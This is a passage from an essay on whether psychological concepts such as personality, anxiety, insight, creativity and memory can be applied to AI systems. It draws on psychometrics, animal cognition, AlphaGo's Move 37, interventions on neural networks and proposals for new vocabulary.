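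A human-like score on a personality test is not enough to show that an AI system has a human-like personality. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, criticise studies that conclude that language models have human-like personalities because their average scores match ours. Suppose a test of extraversion asks people to rate "I am talkative" and "I am quiet" from 1 to 5, and the scorer reverses the second answer by subtracting it from 6. A program that answers 4 to everything gets 4 and 2, an average of 3. In one human sample, the averages for different traits ranged from 2.89 to 3.66, so this program's score would look normal.

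Psychologists have a stricter test, called measurement invariance. They model the answer to question i as

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

where ξ is the person's real level of the trait, λᵢ is how strongly the answer depends on it, αᵢ is the answer's starting level, and εᵢ is noise. In people, λ is positive for "I am talkative" and negative for "I am quiet". In the program that always answers 4, both are zero. If these numbers differ between people and language models, a score of 3 does not mean the same thing in both, and Sühr and colleagues report that the Big Five personality test fails this check. But passing it would not show that the same mechanism produced the answers, since a good imitation of human answers should reproduce the pattern too.

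Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, applies the idea of a homeostatic cluster to general intelligence. He wants tests to check whether a system's abilities stay together under stress, for instance by repeating the tests days later or without outside aids. A model that scores 70 per cent on reasoning problems today and 30 per cent on similar ones tomorrow has not shown a stable ability. This check is useful, but if a chatbot forgets once its external memory is removed, we learn that its memory was external, not that it had none.

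The condition about errors draws on *The signature-testing approach to mapping biological and artificial intelligences*, in which Taylor and colleagues propose looking for signatures. A model trained on human text may copy human mistakes, so shared errors are stronger evidence if people seldom write about them.

### What an intervention can settle

Research on learned helplessness shows how much an intervention can add. In the 1960s, Martin Seligman and Steven Maier found that dogs given shocks they could not control later failed to escape shocks they could have ended. The usual explanation was that the dogs had learned that nothing they did mattered. But passivity might instead be the normal response to long-lasting shocks, and animals might overcome it only if they learn that they have control. Both theories predict the same behaviour, so decades of shock experiments could not show which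 was right.

Amat and colleagues found a case where the predictions differ. They let rats end their shocks by turning a wheel, but silenced the part of the prefrontal cortex thought to suppress passivity when an animal senses it has control. The older theory predicted that these rats would be fine, because they had learned nothing harmful. A day later, they were as passive in a new task as rats that had never had control. Maier and Seligman eventually concluded that passivity is the default response and that animals learn control.

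*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) sets three conditions for calling an AI system anxious, addicted or helpless in the human sense. Researchers must show that the system's experience caused a change, that no explanation unrelated to the human process accounts for the change, and that the change fits one theory of that process better than rival theories. To test for helplessness, for example, they could give two copies of a program identical actions and rewards, but make the rewards depend on the actions for only one copy.

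For language models, the main alternative to attributing a psychological state is that the model is extrapolating from what people have written. In a 2025 study, GPT-4's score on an anxiety questionnaire rose after it read stories of traumatic events and fell when a relaxation exercise followed them. Schulz and Scheuber asked three models from other companies what a person would score after reading the same texts. The models correctly predicted the direction and approximate size of both changes. So the scores can't show whether GPT-4 was in an anxious state or was producing a plausible continuation of the text. They don't rule out such a state either, because a model that had one would have given the same answers.

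Schulz and Scheuber then reviewed 43 studies that used psychiatric terms for machines or produced comparable states in them. None had ruled out extrapolation from training text. Three had tested a psychiatric theory against its rivals, all inconclusively. This poor record for psychiatric concepts doesn't extend to every psychological concept, since researchers have done much better with prediction errors and with how models track the beliefs of characters in stories.

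### Was Move 37 creative?

In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo played five games of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game astonished the commentators. Dean (2026) recalls in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* that the engineers put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. Lee said, "Surely, AlphaGo is creative." One of the engineers called AlphaGo "really a very, very simple program", and Dean, who teaches the methods behind it, basically agrees. Both descriptions could be right, because a simple program may still produce moves nobody expected.

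Halina (2021), in *Insightful artificial intelligence*, judges AlphaGo by the standards psychologists apply to animals. In one experiment, food hangs from a perch on a string too long for a raven to pull up in one go, so the bird has to pull, hold the slack under its foot and pull again. One raven did this at least five times in a row on its first attempt, after only a few pecks at the string. Researchers who credit such birds with insight usually think the birds can try out actions in their minds and understand general properties of objects, such as rigidity, that matter well beyond the task.

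Researchers can be too quick to credit an animal with the second ability. In 2002, a New Caledonian crow named Betty became famous for bending a straight wire into a hook to lift out a bucket of food. Researchers thought she might understand how hooks work. But she sometimes tried to use the end she had not bent, which was an early sign that her success might not have come from understanding hooks. Researchers later found that wild crows of her species make hooked tools naturally.

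AlphaGo plainly tries out moves before playing them. One neural network, trained at first on 160,000 games by strong human players, suggests promising moves. Another estimates which side is likely to win from a given position. The program combines them in a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search, in which it plays out many imaginary continuations. DeepMind's 2016 description of the program gives a rule for choosing the next move to simulate. It picks the one with the highest value of

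Q + cP√N / (1 + n)

where

- Q is the average result of simulating that move so far, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win;
- P is the probability that the first network gives the move;
- N is the number of simulations so far from this position;
- n is how many of them tried this move;
- c is a constant that sets how much the program explores.

Suppose c is 1 and there are two moves, an obvious one with P = 0.40 and an odd one with P = 0.01. The program starts with the obvious move and finds an average result of 0.20. After 400 simulations, that move scores 0.20 + 0.40 × 20/401 = 0.22, and the untried odd move scores 0.01 × 20 = 0.20. By 480 simulations, the odd move scores 0.219 and the obvious move 0.218, so the program tries the odd move. If the results are good, its Q rises and the program simulates it more often. The program finally plays whichever move it has simulated most.

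Halina argues that AlphaGo's search resembles imagining different scenarios. AlphaGo can evaluate a move without playing it, and can reject a move without having lost a real game by playing it. The search also lets it go beyond the moves its training favours.

But AlphaGo can play only standard Go on a 19 by 19 board. In Tibetan Go, a player who occupies all four corner points gets a bonus. Human players can usually adapt to such a change, but AlphaGo can't. A later program, AlphaZero, mastered chess and shogi as well as Go, but had to train separately for each game and could not use what it had learned from one to play another. Halina concludes that AlphaGo lacks the general understanding that insight in animals is supposed to involve.

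An optimist could reply that creativity may be confined to one subject, since a great poet may be hopeless at carpentry. This fairly answers the complaint that AlphaGo can only play Go. It is a weaker answer to AlphaGo's failure at Tibetan Go, because we would expect a great poet to cope with an unfamiliar rhyme scheme.

Go programs and human players also make different errors. Human players learn proverbs such as "the second line is the route to defeat", which help them but can also make them overlook good moves. AlphaGo often played on the second line to its advantage. But in 2023 an amateur, Kellin Pelrine, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a very strong program built on similar principles, by slowly encircling its stones, which a human opponent would have noticed.

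Engineers can also switch off the search. Without it, AlphaGo's first network still won 85 per cent of its games against Pachi, an advanced amateur program. AlphaGo could play well without imagining anything, so its strength alone is not evidence that simulation produced a particular move. A direct test would be to give the program the position before Move 37 and see whether it chooses the same move with little or no search.

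Whether a concept transfers depends on what we want to explain about AlphaGo:

| Purpose | Concept | Does it transfer? |
|---|---|---|
| Explain how AlphaGo can evaluate a move it has never played | Mental simulation | Yes, in a broad sense that does not require a brain |
| Predict how it will cope with new rules | Insight based on general understanding | No |
| Describe its effect on how people play Go | Transformational creativity | Yes, as a shallow description |

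The philosopher Margaret Boden uses the term "transformational creativity" for changing the way people think about a whole subject. Halina credits AlphaGo with it, and professional Go players did revise some long-held ideas after studying its games. But the term describes what AlphaGo achieved, not how it did so, so we can apply it without assuming that AlphaGo's process resembles a human artist's.

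This verdict applies only to AlphaGo. In October 2026 Quanta Magazine's weekly dispatch *Transformation* reported on 377 proofs from OpenAI. Systems that work across so many problems can't be dismissed as limited to one game. To decide whether they are creative in the way mathematicians are, we would have to look at how they find their proofs and where they get stuck.

### Two objections

Critics may say that this approach makes the question too easy. If "memory" can have one boundary for medicine and another for software design, anyone who wants to say that a chatbot remembers can choose a domain where it does. The philosopher Laura Franklin-Hall objects more generally that if kinds are relative to domains, which kinds exist depends on the projects we happen to have. Boyle replies that our interests determine only which domain we study. Once we choose one, we have to discover which categories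 work there. Explaining the living world would still require the category of cuttlefish even if nobody cared about biology.

Her reply works for a domain like biology, but less well for one invented to fit the answer, such as "systems that use stored information about customers". The condition about rival concepts helps here. In that domain, "database" would probably predict as much as "memory" does, so "memory" would not be indispensable. Someone might also establish a concept for one purpose and then use it for another. For example, we may have good reason to call AlphaGo's search mental simulation, but that would not justify expecting AlphaGo to daydream.

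The other objection is that researchers only partly understand the mechanisms of large models, so they often can't check whether a capacity has the same basis in a model as in an animal. This is true, but as *Mechanistic?* (2024) points out, researchers can intervene on a network in ways that are impossible with a human brain. Finding internal activity that correlates with a concept isn't enough, because the network may not use that activity.

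To find out, researchers can copy activity from one input to another, as they did with the stories about beliefs. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) calls this an interchange intervention. Suppose we think a network adds three numbers by adding the first two and then the third. Given 1, 2 and 3, it should form the subtotal 3 and output 6, and given 4, 5 and 6, it should form the subtotal 9. We then copy the activity that we think represents 9 into the first calculation. If we are right, the network will output 9 + 3 = 12. If it still outputs 6, that activity was not serving as the subtotal.

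The method can only test an explanation that someone has already proposed, and outside researchers can't use it on models whose inner workings companies keep secret. Even a complete map of those workings may not be enough. Biologists have charted every connection in the nervous system of a small worm and still don't understand how it produces all of the worm's behaviour. For many capacities of the largest models, we don't yet know whether the concept transfers.

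### New words for machines

Some researchers would rather replace the old concepts than test whether they fit. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that machines group things in ways people have no words for. They suggest that AlphaGo's Move 37 may reflect a general idea that nobody has yet identified. This has some support from chess, where Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted unfamiliar strategic concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters.

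Hewitt and colleagues also hope that new words will make researchers less likely to see what they expect. In 2017 OpenAI found a unit in a network whose activity indicated fairly well whether a review was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would give the unit's concept a new label, as a reminder that it may differ from human sentiment in undiscovered ways.

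Their method adds a new word to a language model's vocabulary and adjusts the numbers that represent it, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. In one experiment, they tried to teach Google's Gemma a word for variety. Asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, Gemma nearly always said 5 or 7. Its chance of finding the right number was only about 20 per cent after 100 guesses, compared with 69 per cent after ten random guesses. With the new word in the prompt, its guesses varied much more.

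That experiment taught the machine a human concept. Psychological explanation requires the reverse, a word that gives us access to one of the machine's own concepts, and the evidence for that is thinner. The researchers trained a word to stand for what Gemma itself counts as a good answer. When they used the word to ask for extremely good answers, Gemma rated the results 3.8 out of 5 on average, against 3.2 when they asked for the opposite. The word had some effect, but we can't learn much about Gemma's standards from this.

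Some of the same researchers followed this up in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025). They trained a new word that made Gemma answer in a single sentence, then asked Gemma for synonyms. One was "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" cut the average length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The word also worked on Gemini, another Google model, although English speakers wouldn't take "lack" to mean "brief". So a model may use even an ordinary word in a way we wouldn't guess, and we need to check its definition of a new word before relying on it.

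*Machine Psychometrics* takes a less radical approach and proposes a profile of each system, called a Mindprint. The profile includes how well the system's confidence matches its accuracy and how easily users can talk it out of a correct answer. The paper also uses signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for human judgments, to distinguish two causes of false answers. A model may be unable to distinguish the questions it can answer correctly from those it can't, or it may be able to distinguish them and answer anyway. Two models with the same error rate could therefore need different remedies.

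This distinction transfers to AI systems because it depends only on how a system's answers relate to its evidence. Other names in the profile, such as "suggestibility" and "confabulation", carry the risk that Shevlin and Halina saw in rich psychological terms. *Machine Psychometrics* itself warns that confabulation in a program is not the same as confabulation in a neurological patient.

Using existing psychological terms for AI systems can mislead people even when everyone is careful at first. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) warns of the jingle fallacy, the mistake of treating two things as the same because they share a name. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) describes how researchers can benefit from this ambiguity. They call a model's intermediate text "reasoning", which suggests thought, and can say they meant the word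 in a purely technical sense when someone objects.

New words also cause problems. Boyle notes that they are hard to adopt consistently, attract less attention, and lead to arguments about which field gets to keep the familiar term. They can also hide a real connection between two categories that grew out of the same question. The jangle fallacy, the opposite of the jingle fallacy, is mistaking one thing for two because it has two names. If engineers had invented a word for the chatbot's store of notes, users might never have expected it to forget as people do, but researchers would also have had less reason to try psychologists' memory tests.
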